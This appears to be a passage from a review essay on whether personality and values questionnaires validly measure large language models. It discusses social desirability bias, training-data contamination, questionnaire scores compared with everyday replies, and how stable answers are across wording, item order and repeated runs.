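Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items each prompt contained. Every prompt started a fresh context. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
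|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 (downwards) |

All eight models showed the bias. The average shift between prompts with one item and prompts with ten ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

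Salecha and colleagues think the models work out that they are taking a personality test. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a single item and told it that the item came from a Big Five survey, its scores shifted about as much as they did with five unlabelled items. A longer prompt or earlier answers can't explain that result.

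The shift persisted when the items were paraphrased or reordered, but it was 0.76 points when all the items were forward-keyed and 0.37 when all were reverse-keyed. If a growing tendency to agree increases the shift in the forward-keyed version and reduces it by the same amount in the reverse-keyed one, the part due to desirability is the average of the two, about 0.57 points. That estimate is rough, because the shift on the ordinary mixed questionnaire was about 0.8 points, larger than on either version.

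The study also reports an alpha above 0.93 for all 100 items together. Items from five supposedly separate traits shouldn't form one consistent scale, but a general preference for approved answers would make them do so. However, with 100 items, an average correlation of 0.12 gives an alpha of 0.93, so the shared influence doesn't have to be strong.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) extended the design to questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models answered as a random member of the public, seeing the items either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the scores were significantly more desirable when the items appeared together. O'Malley warns that this design can't isolate the effect of recognising what the items measure, because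 showing them together also lengthens the prompt and may push the answers towards a clinical register.

In the published averages, GPT-4o mini scored 17.5 out of 27 for depression when it saw the items one at a time and 5.6 when it saw them together, while the general population averages about 3. In all 14 cases the more desirable score was also closer to the population average, which is roughly what the models were prompted to give. The answers to isolated items were therefore not an honest baseline that the models departed from when they saw the items together.

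Newer models can identify which answers people approve of. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 characters, and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in the approved direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the researchers presented the same statements in pairs of about equal desirability, only four shifts remained significant. So the models were following desirability, but they had been told to, and the experiment didn't measure how much they do so without instruction.

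A model doesn't need to recognise a questionnaire to answer this way. Survey researchers often describe invented people and vary their attributes at random, which reduces socially desirable answers by making the study's purpose harder to see. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such surveys to people and to eleven models. German respondents felt less close to people from predominantly Muslim countries, whereas some models rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Negative biases against marginalised groups still appeared in less explicit tasks. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group is enough to trigger the answer models learned in training, so disguising the survey's purpose achieves little.

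### What models remember of the questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, used five tasks to test 21 models on the BFI-44, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), a questionnaire on moral foundations and one on dark personality traits.

| Task | Measure | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number | Edits needed, relative to average item length | 1.92 | 1.34 |
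| Fill in a missing keyword | Share correct | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Name the construct | F1 (1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Give the score for each answer option | Average error in points | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Choose the answer that earns a given score | Average error in points | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Only the first two tasks test memory. Models mostly failed to recite the items, but many refused or paraphrased, so they may still have seen the text. The keyword task gives better evidence because the missing words are hard to infer from context, as with "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is ...". GPT-5 filled in 82% of the missing words on the BFI-44. Across all 21 models the figure was 36%, which suggests partial memory at best.

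The other three tasks depend more on understanding than on memory. The prompts supplied the item and either its construct or a list of constructs, and the two scoring prompts told the model to reverse the scoring when needed. Someone who had never seen the BFI-44 could work out that "tends to be lazy" concerns conscientiousness and that disagreement earns the high score. Han and colleagues treat success on these tasks as evidence of contamination, but they had no newly written items for comparison.

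Their last task still matters for interpreting scores. On a five-point scale with targets of 1, 3 and 5, random answers would miss by 1.73 points on average. The models missed by an average of 0.35 on the BFI-44, and all three GPT-5 models hit every target. If someone asks such a model for an agreeableness score of 5, it will produce that score, and the item scores will be perfectly consistent.

### Questionnaires compared with everyday replies

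If a model's consistency comes from a disposition, it should also appear where the wording doesn't reveal what is being measured. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, looked for it in replies to everyday queries. They used eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model answered long and short questionnaires on values (PVQ-40 and PVQ-21) and personality (BFI-44 and BFI-10). The researchers averaged over two orders of the answer options.

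The replies came from a dataset that Han, Choi and colleagues built in *Value Portrait* (2025). It contains 104 queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, such as one about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query. About 46 of the 681 participants rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and all participants also completed the PVQ-21 and BFI-10. Song and colleagues tagged a reply with benevolence if people with higher benevolence scores tended to identify more with it, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30.

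The models never wrote replies of their own for the main comparison. Song and colleagues computed how probable each model found each fixed reply:

log P(reply) = sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each construct, they averaged these values over the tagged replies to each query and then over queries. The results are large negative numbers, such as −162 for benevolence and −198 for power in Qwen 2.5 72B, and only their ranking within a model is meaningful. The table gives the average rank correlation between profiles.

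| Profiles compared | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The gap between the top row and the others is statistically significant for both values and personality. A high correlation is easier to get in the top row, because the short questionnaires mostly repeat or shorten items from the long ones. Models also differ widely around the averages. On the BFI-44, the correlation with the replies was 0.90 for Qwen 3 235B and −0.50 for Gemma 3 27B, though with only five traits to rank, a few swaps in order can produce differences this large.

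Song and colleagues tested consistency within a single model by calculating the share of variance in its item scores that the construct labels explain. For example, if a model scores 5, 5 and 4 on three agreeableness items and 2, 1 and 1 on three neuroticism items, the labels explain 93% of the variance. Unlike with alpha, it is clear whose variation this statistic describes, because it uses only one model's answers.

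The labels explained 52.6% of the variance on the PVQ-40 and 49.2% on the BFI-44, compared with about 23% and 9% for randomly shuffled labels. For the replies, the labels explained about 4% of the variance for values and 2% for personality, no more than chance. A model that seemed consistently agreeable on the questionnaire did not consistently favour the replies that agreeable people identified with.

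The published trait averages suggest that much of the questionnaire's structure is a contrast between neuroticism and the other four traits taken together. In six of the eight models, this contrast accounts for at least 79% of the variance that the BFI-44 labels explain, and the median across all eight is about 92%. These models rate four approved traits high and one disapproved trait low, which requires them only to distinguish flattering statements from unflattering ones, not to recognise five constructs.

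The models can, however, recognise the constructs in questionnaire items. Song and colleagues asked seven of them whether each item measures a given construct, yes or no, and scored the answers by F1, which balances missed constructs against false alarms. Average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the replies. Constructs are rarer among the replies, which lowers F1, but that doesn't explain the difference. Always answering yes would score about 0.33 on the BFI-44, 0.18 on the PVQ-40 and 0.12 on the replies, so the models did far better than this on the questionnaires and slightly worse on the replies.

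### Rewriting the items

The evidence so far shows only a correlation between recognisable wording and consistent answers. To test whether the wording causes the consistency, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make the construct less obvious, keeping the keying and answer format. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and "Can be somewhat careless" became "sometimes sends the email before noticing the attachment is missing".

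| | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by construct | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.492 | 0.241 |
| Models' recognition of the construct (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Rank agreement with the replies | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

On the BFI-44, the variance explained fell in all eight models (p = 0.004). On the PVQ-40, it fell in five and rose in three, and the average drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). A small effect is expected there, because models could recognise the values almost as easily after the rewriting. Agreement with the replies rose for both questionnaires, which also fits the idea that obvious wording distorts the original profiles.

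Models identified the constructs measured by sentences the researchers had just written, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68. The models could not have memorised these sentences, so most of the recognition must come from understanding the text. Replacing a famous questionnaire with an unpublished one would therefore not prevent models from recognising what the items measure.

The rewriting probably also changed, at least in part, what the items measure. "Is relaxed, handles stress well" became "sleeps soundly the night before a big exam or presentation", which a calm person with insomnia would deny and which cannot literally apply to a language model. Another item, about being "sophisticated in art, music, or literature", became one about knowing which translation of a novel to pick, which is closer to knowledge than to openness. Any single concrete act has many causes besides the trait, so people's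 answers to the new items might also correlate less strongly with one another. Song and colleagues have no human answers to the rewritten items. If the structure fell by half in people too, the drop in the models would be weak evidence about recognition.

The new wording may also have made it less clear which answer is approved. "Is depressed, blue" is unflattering, but many people would admit to having days when getting out of bed takes real effort. Most of the BFI-44 structure was a contrast between approved and disapproved traits, so this change could have weakened the structure even if models recognised the construct just as well. The experiment shows that the consistency depends heavily on wording, but not whether it comes from recognising the construct or recognising the approved answer.

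A comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions slightly strengthens the case that models recognise what an item measures. Instruction tuning raised the average variance explained from 0.417 to 0.613 on the original PVQ-40, but made almost no difference on the rewritten items (0.453 and 0.447). Tuning therefore seems to have had an effect only where the value being measured was easy to see. The contrast appeared in all four pairs, but the test used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with so few pairs, and the BFI-44 showed no consistent pattern.

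### Are fixed replies a fair measure of behaviour?

Song and colleagues describe their measure as lying between a questionnaire and free writing. One advantage is that people's ratings, rather than a researcher's impression, link each reply to a construct. But the measure's low agreement with the questionnaires is evidence against the questionnaires only if the measure would have detected a disposition that was present.

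Reply length can distort the scores, because each extra token lowers a reply's total log-probability, whatever the reply expresses. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the gap between the highest and lowest value is 43. If each extra token lowers the total by 1.5, a difference of 29 tokens would account for the whole gap. When Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with per-token averages, the agreement between replies and the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04. The gap between the two kinds of agreement therefore remains, but the values profile depends a good deal on the scoring rule.

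The fixed replies are also not always ones the model would be likely to give. The researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every query and ranked all 15 by probability. If the five fixed replies were about as probable as the model's own, the most probable of them would rank between second and third on average. Its actual average rank was 5.7. For both Gemma models the median was 11, the lowest rank possible, so for at least half the queries all of the model's own replies were more probable than any fixed one. For half of the models, the method mostly compares replies that those models would seldom write, although Song and colleagues read the overall result as reassuring.

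The tags also contain noise. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.30 or more arises by chance about 2% of the time. If no reply had any real link to a construct, testing 520 replies against 15 constructs would still produce roughly 170 tags, compared with the 514 in the dataset.

At least for values, people's ratings suggest that the replies still carry some signal that is absent from the models' probabilities. The researchers assigned the tags using half of the raters and examined the ratings of the other half. Value labels explained 8.4% of the variance in those ratings, against 2.3% expected by chance, and 2.2% of the variance in the models' probabilities. For personality, people's ratings showed no significant structure either, so its absence from the models' probabilities is uninformative. The comparison with replies is therefore more convincing for values, and the rewriting experiment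 is more convincing for personality.

Even for values, the comparison changes two things at once, because the questionnaires combine obvious items with self-ratings and the new measure combines less obvious texts with probabilities. *Value Portrait* also tested less obvious texts with self-ratings, by asking 44 models to rate how similar the same replies were to their own thoughts. The models gave high ratings to replies linked to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low ratings to those linked to power, achievement and tradition. That looks much like a socially approved questionnaire profile, although models can hardly recognise the constructs in these texts. Part of the gap that Song and colleagues found may therefore come from the difference between rating text and writing it, regardless of how the items are worded.

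Song and colleagues also told models to answer as particular kinds of people, such as a man, an old person or a left-wing voter. The models' PVQ-40 scores shifted in directions that resembled real group differences in a European survey of 37,398 people. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.60 for the questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. They conclude that questionnaires overstate how well models can play such roles. For the replies, though, the similarity was −0.59 with the male persona and 0.62 with the female one. Men's and women's deviations from the survey average are mirror images, so the two personas must have moved the reply probabilities in a similar direction along the contrast between men and women. Adding any persona prompt may have changed which replies were probable, regardless of who it described.

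### Recognition and disposition together

A model can recognise what an item measures and also have the trait, so high F1 scores for recognition are not evidence that it lacks the trait. Anxious people know that "worries a lot" is about anxiety, and knowing this lets them answer truthfully. Most human personality items make it obvious what they measure, and psychologists still use them. A model might likewise identify an item as a question about agreeableness, correctly report that it is agreeable, and behave agreeably.

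Consistent answers are weaker evidence of a disposition when a model can recognise what the items measure. Suppose the chance that a model has the disposition is 50% to begin with, and that a model with the disposition answers consistently 95% of the time. If a model without it answers consistently only 10% of the time, consistent answers raise the probability of the disposition to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. If a model without it can recognise the approved answers and so answers consistently 90% of the time, the same answers raise the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. With people, researchers can use evidence that doesn't come from the respondent, such as ratings by friends, and they know that faking is a problem mainly when something is at stake.

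A stronger version of this reply is that training may have produced the approved conduct as well as the approved answers. If a company trains a model to be considerate, its agreeableness ratings will presumably rise, and the higher ratings may be accurate. The matched pairs offer a limited test of this. Instruction tuning raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average, but the probabilities of the corresponding replies rose in seven and fell in five. One would expect this result if the training had changed self-description more than conduct, although the weaknesses of the reply measure apply here too.

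Desirability doesn't predict every difference between the two methods either. Ye and colleagues report that models avoid claiming less approved values such as hedonism in direct self-reports but reveal them in indirect prompts. In all eight models studied by Song and colleagues, power ranked higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40, as that finding would predict, but hedonism ranked lower. In the data from Sakai and colleagues, GPT-5 scored well above people on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and well below them on neuroticism. Its extraversion score was 3.10, close to the human average of 3.18, whereas a model that gave the approved answer to everything would also have claimed to be outgoing.

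## Stability across item order, wording and repeated runs

A model may recognise what every item measures and still answer differently when a researcher shuffles the questionnaire or changes a few words. The third premise of the argument from consistency is that the agreement survives such changes. A paper that calls a model's answers "consistent" may mean any of four things:

- The items of one scale agree with one another.
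- The model gives the same answers when it receives the identical prompt again.
- The model gives the same answer to different wordings of one item.
- The answer to an item doesn't depend on which items came before it.

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguished consistency between items, which alpha describes, from consistency within an item. They tested the latter by rewording a question slightly and checking whether the answer changed. The invented ratings below, for three agreeableness items after reverse scoring, show that a model can have any of the four properties without the others.

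| Model | First run | Same prompt again | Items reworded | Items reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| E | 5, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 3 |

Five hypothetical models illustrate different kinds of stability. Model A gives the same answers every time, but its answers to items about the same trait are inconsistent with each other. Model B's answers are consistent within each run, but its agreeableness score changes between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Model C's answers change only when the items are reworded, and model D's only when they are reordered. Model E changes every answer when the items are reworded or reordered, but its average is 4 each time. A researcher who compares single answers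 would call model E unstable, while one who compares averages would call it stable. Several of the disagreements between published studies result from that choice.

### Checks that a model can hardly fail

At temperature zero, a model given the same prompt repeats its computation, so a second run copies the first and adds no new evidence. A program that rated each item by its number of letters would also have perfect retest reliability, without measuring personality. Retesting people is informative because their mood, memory and circumstances change between sittings, so stable scores are evidence of a trait that persists despite those changes.

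*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of stability in the same seven models. Each model took a 120-item Big Five questionnaire three times, and the study counted the items that received the same answer every time. In one condition, nothing changed between runs. In others, the wording of the items or the order of the answer options changed with each run. The first three columns of the table come from runs in which each item was presented in a fresh context.

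| Model | Same prompt | Three item wordings | Three option orders | Three option orders, earlier answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 72% | 12% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 54% | 45% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 58% | 37% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 28% | 24% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 55% | 8% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 47% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 54% | 54% | 67% |

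Llama 3.1 8B repeated all its answers when nothing changed, but only 8% of them stayed the same across both changes of option order. Random choice among five options would give 4%. The measure is strict, since a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 1 to 5, but the perfect retest result did not predict how often the answers would change when the options were reordered.

The GPT models fell short of 100% consistency even at temperature zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends retests at that setting because rounding in parallel computation and unannounced model updates can change the output. A retest can detect this technical variation and, at higher temperatures, also show whether chance often changes the answer. Contreras found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs on a questionnaire he built for language models.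 He calls this "fundamentally different from human test-retest reliability", where memory, mood and context introduce noise.

When each item gets a fresh context, item order can't affect the answers, because the model sees only one item in each context. Meyer et al. and Jung et al. asked every item separately, which is a sound way to keep order effects out of the scores. But this procedure can't show that a model is insensitive to order, and the same model's answers may depend heavily on order when the items appear in one conversation.

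Sandhan and colleagues tested how heavily models rely on their earlier answers. The models normally chose the middle option for about two or three of 120 items. When the researchers replaced every earlier answer in the model's context with that option, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it throughout. If a model copies its earlier answers this readily, its first few answers will determine the rest.

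Copying also casts doubt on the last column of the table, because agreement gained by copying earlier answers is not better evidence of a trait. Agreement between option orders rose in all seven models when they could see their earlier answers, which Sandhan and colleagues attribute to the models using those answers as examples to follow. Seeing the earlier answers also shifted the personality profiles, most of all in the two GPT models.

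### PERSIST

The largest study of item order and wording is *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their test framework, PERSIST, uses the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions one at a time, in 250 random orders, and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked. In other comparisons, they varied the persona, the visible history and whether the model reasoned in writing before answering. They collected more than two million answers.

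Every run outside the reasoning experiment used temperature zero, so changes in the answers came almost entirely from changes in the input. The main measure is the standard deviation of each question's answers across runs.

The abstract reports 25 open-source models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two closed Claude models, and gives 671 billion as the largest size. According to that section, the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models appear only in the reasoning experiment, which leaves 23 for everything else. The headline result is that even models above 400 billion parameters have standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Only one of the 23, Llama 3.1 405B, is that large, although the chart legends also name DeepSeek V3.

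A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. An average of 0.3 over many questions could also hide a few questions on which the answer swings widely. Either way, the figure is hard to judge without a human comparison, which the study lacks. A rough one is possible from the retest reliability of about 0.80 that Lin cites for the BFI-2. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the typical error in one person's score is

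0.7 × √(1 − 0.80) = 0.31

That is the error in an average over many items, and single answers vary more. People therefore appear at least as variable over eight weeks as the large models were across question orders. The comparison favors the models in one respect, because people's moods and even traits can change in eight weeks, whereas shuffling the questions should not change a model's answers. Still, a standard deviation of 0.3 on questionnaire items is far too little evidence for the abstract's conclusion that current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency".

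Answers varied less as model size increased. Tosato and colleagues warn that this may be partly because larger models give more extreme scores, which leave less room to vary. If a model answers only 4 or 5, its standard deviation is 0.5 when its average is 4.5, but 0.3 when its average is 4.9.

Paraphrasing made the answers of the four largest models more variable than reordering alone did, while the 19 smaller models showed no significant difference. Visible history made the small models more variable and the large ones less so. The significance levels for the large models need some caution, because the paper reports p-values below 0.01 and 0.001, but a two-sided signed-rank test on four models cannot give one below 0.125. The tests must have used something other than models, probably questions, as independent cases.

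Human questionnaires include items about things models don't have, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. Tosato and colleagues rewrote such items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The models' answers to the adapted questionnaires were about as variable as their answers to the originals (p = 0.286), and less certain. However, the adapted versions have not themselves been validated.

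Variability rose with reasoning effort in the two GPT-OSS models, and it was higher with reasoning than without in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude comparisons. Most models that reasoned also became more certain of each individual answer. These effects could both arise if the model writes a different justification each time and then follows it confidently.

This experiment ran at temperature 0.6, however, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. A reasoning model samples hundreds of words before it answers, any of which may change the answer, whereas a model that answers directly samples only a number. The question order also changed with every run. The increase therefore reflects both sampling noise and sensitivity to order, and separating them would require repeated runs in a fixed order.

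Giving a model a detailed persona does not reliably make its answers more stable. Answers varied less with a Buddhist monk persona than with the default assistant, but a persona with schizophrenia made them vary more.

### Earlier results that seem to conflict

PERSIST came after two years of contradictory findings. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) used three prompts from three earlier studies to give the 300-item IPIP questionnaire to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models. One prompt labelled the options with letters, one numbered them, and one asked for a score from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's average for openness was 4.48, 3.32 or 2.57, depending on the prompt. Including tests that reversed the options or scales, 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT showed statistically significant differences. People's scores, by contrast, hardly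 change when researchers reverse the options.

These averages look like raw ratings rather than trait scores, though. With one set of reversed options, Llama 2 13B averaged 4.0 on the 60 neuroticism items with a standard deviation of zero, and between 3.92 and 3.98 on the other four traits. Since 27 of the neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, a model that rated everything 4 would have a mixture of 4s and 2s after reverse scoring. Either the model rated every forward-keyed item 4 and every reverse-keyed item 2, or nobody reversed the answers, which seems likelier. In that case, much of the difference between prompts is a change in the number the model chose most often. A model that switched from rating everything 4 to rating everything 3 would lose a full point on the raw average but only 0.1 on the properly scored one. Gupta and colleagues did find that format changes the answers, but the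 effect on trait scores may have been smaller than their figures suggest.

Shu and colleagues tested up to 17 models on 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 instruments, varying the prompts. Some changes were trivial, such as adding a space after the final colon. With that extra space, Falcon-7B gave no valid answers, while GPT-4 kept 88% to 95% of its answers across all the trivial changes. Other changes affected the content by replacing "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false", reversing the two options, or negating the statement. A consistent model should reverse its answer when the statement is negated, but ten of 15 models performed at about chance level or worse on this test. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 60% on every content test.

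The negated questions are the most valuable part of the design. A model that answers yes 90% of the time regardless of the question will match its own earlier answer in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and one that always answers yes will always match. Shu and colleagues suspect that BLOOMZ-1B1, which was consistent between answer labels but poor on negation, has such a bias. High agreement between wordings can therefore come from the same response bias that inflates alpha.

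Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two option orders, for 2,500 settings per model. On the BFI, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people, which they considered satisfactory reliability. They also tested GPT-3.5 every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, which is more informative than an immediate rerun. Its averages moved by about 0.2 or 0.3 points at most, across a change of version.

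Models differ less from one another than people do, so a smaller spread than in humans doesn't make a questionnaire reliable for them. The appendix gives enough data to estimate the reliability directly.

| Model | Agreeableness, mean (SD) | Neuroticism, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.13 (0.38) | 2.35 (0.42) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.30 (0.81) | 1.48 (0.72) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.22 (0.46) | 2.36 (0.52) |
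| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.07 (0.65) | 2.13 (0.73) |

The four models' average agreeableness scores have a variance of 0.01, while the variance across settings within a model averages 0.36. If someone tested each model once, in a randomly chosen setting, the reliability of the differences between models would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.36), or about 0.03. It would be 0.31 for neuroticism and between these values for the other three traits. Four models is a small sample, and some of the settings were harsh, including machine translations into nine languages. Even so, one paper's score for one model can hardly be compared with another paper's score for a second model when the prompts differ. GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied about as much between settings as scores vary between people, although Huang and colleagues list it among the consistent models.

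Their comparison of single factors found few large effects because it averaged over all the other factors. For instance, the 500 settings with one instruction had almost the same average as the other 2,000. But an instruction that raises scores in one language and lowers them in another would also show no average effect. The outliers, about 3% of GPT-3.5's results, came from combinations of factors, nearly all of them numbered options in descending order with Arabic or Chinese. Gupta and colleagues compared individual prompts, which keeps the effects of such combinations visible.

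Huang and colleagues offer other explanations. They suggest that the models Shu and colleagues tested were too small, but the published version of that study includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also point out that they averaged answers, whereas Gupta and colleagues took the most likely one. Model E in the invented table shows how much this choice can matter.

The studies conflict less on item order than they appear to. Huang and colleagues tested it separately from the five factors behind the 2,500 settings, using GPT-3.5 with 100 settings in the original order, in one shuffled order and in 100 random orders. The averages differed by at most 0.17 points, and no difference was significant at the 5% level. Comparing averages alone could miss orders that push scores in opposite directions, but such effects would widen the spread of scores, which barely grew. The standard deviation did not rise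 for openness and rose most for extraversion, from 0.39 to 0.45, which implies an added order effect of √(0.45² − 0.39²) ≈ 0.22 points.

Sandhan and colleagues compared items in random order, grouped by trait, and rotated through the five traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept much the same profiles, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted markedly, especially when items were grouped by trait. These were also the only two models that had copied the falsified answers every time. Tosato and colleagues found order effects mainly in open models and in single answers, but did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Together, the results suggest that sensitivity to item order depends on how much a model relies on its earlier answers, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

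Better questions may reduce the problem for option order, though apparently not for wording. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, measured sensitivity as the share of answers that change. They compared human questionnaires with TRAIT, their own set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. Averaged over eight models, most of them small, the results for the Big Five were as follows:

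| Questionnaire | Different instruction | Reversed options | Paraphrased item |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 37.2% | 62.0% | 22.9% |
| IPIP-NEO | 44.5% | 62.3% | 24.5% |
| TRAIT | 31.6% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

### Models of 2026

Recent models answer consistently across repeated runs, but there is less evidence on whether their answers stay the same when the items are reordered. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires in English and Chinese, five times each. The repeated answers agreed so closely that the researchers could tell which model had given them. But every run used the same item order, so some of the agreement could come from order effects repeated in each run.

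Changing the language raised some scores, lowered others, and changed which questions the models would answer. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of the items in English and 6% in Chinese. Its scores in the two languages are therefore based partly on different items, and a researcher who drops the items without valid answers will miss this instability.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model's scores varied little over ten runs, but this doesn't show that they would stay stable if the items were reworded. The researchers presented each item in isolation, so item order could not affect the scores.

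Models' answers are still sensitive to wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt and found that PVQ-40 scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in described situations. On a six-point scale with an average of 4, 9.3% is 0.37 points, which is large enough to matter when comparing similar models. The ratio between the two percentages means little because they describe different kinds of measure.

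### Averaging over many wordings

Like any unreliability, instability limits what a score can predict, but researchers can reduce it by averaging. If the effects of different wordings are unrelated, an average over n wordings has 1/n the error variance of a single wording. In the data from Huang and colleagues, a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging over about 9 randomly chosen settings per model for neuroticism and about 140 for agreeableness, on which the models hardly differ.

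*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave AI models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. The models sometimes changed their answers when "God" lost its capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with a z. Averaging over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question gave more stable results, but the average still depends on which paraphrases the researcher includes. It can also hide differences between the answers. For example, a model that answers 1 to half the wordings and 5 to the other half has a stable average of 3, even though it never answers 3.

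*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) measured how much averaging over items improves stability across 50 models. When three items appeared twice with identical prompts, the two answers matched in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Models' averages over 35 items that recurred in different questionnaires correlated at 0.915 between the two occasions, so an average can be stable even when individual answers are not. But those 35 items don't form a scale for any one trait, and a consistent preference for high ratings could by itself produce a stable average.

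Averaging scores across wordings removes only what varies between them. A bias towards approved answers remains, because a paraphrase normally leaves the approved answer as obvious as before, unlike the items that Song and colleagues rewrote to hide what they measured. More stable scores also do not necessarily match behaviour more closely. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), personas made openness scores far more stable between independent sessions, with a correlation of 0.61, but agreement between self-reports and behaviour did not improve correspondingly.

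*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers with published scores, which studies of a model's own personality lack. Six models played patients and completed a questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms in 50 independent runs. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 answers were identical, and in five of the models the scores typically varied by only 2% to 4% of their average. But the scores were systematically too high, and the error was largest for the patients with the mildest symptoms.

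## Whether human factor structures carry over to models

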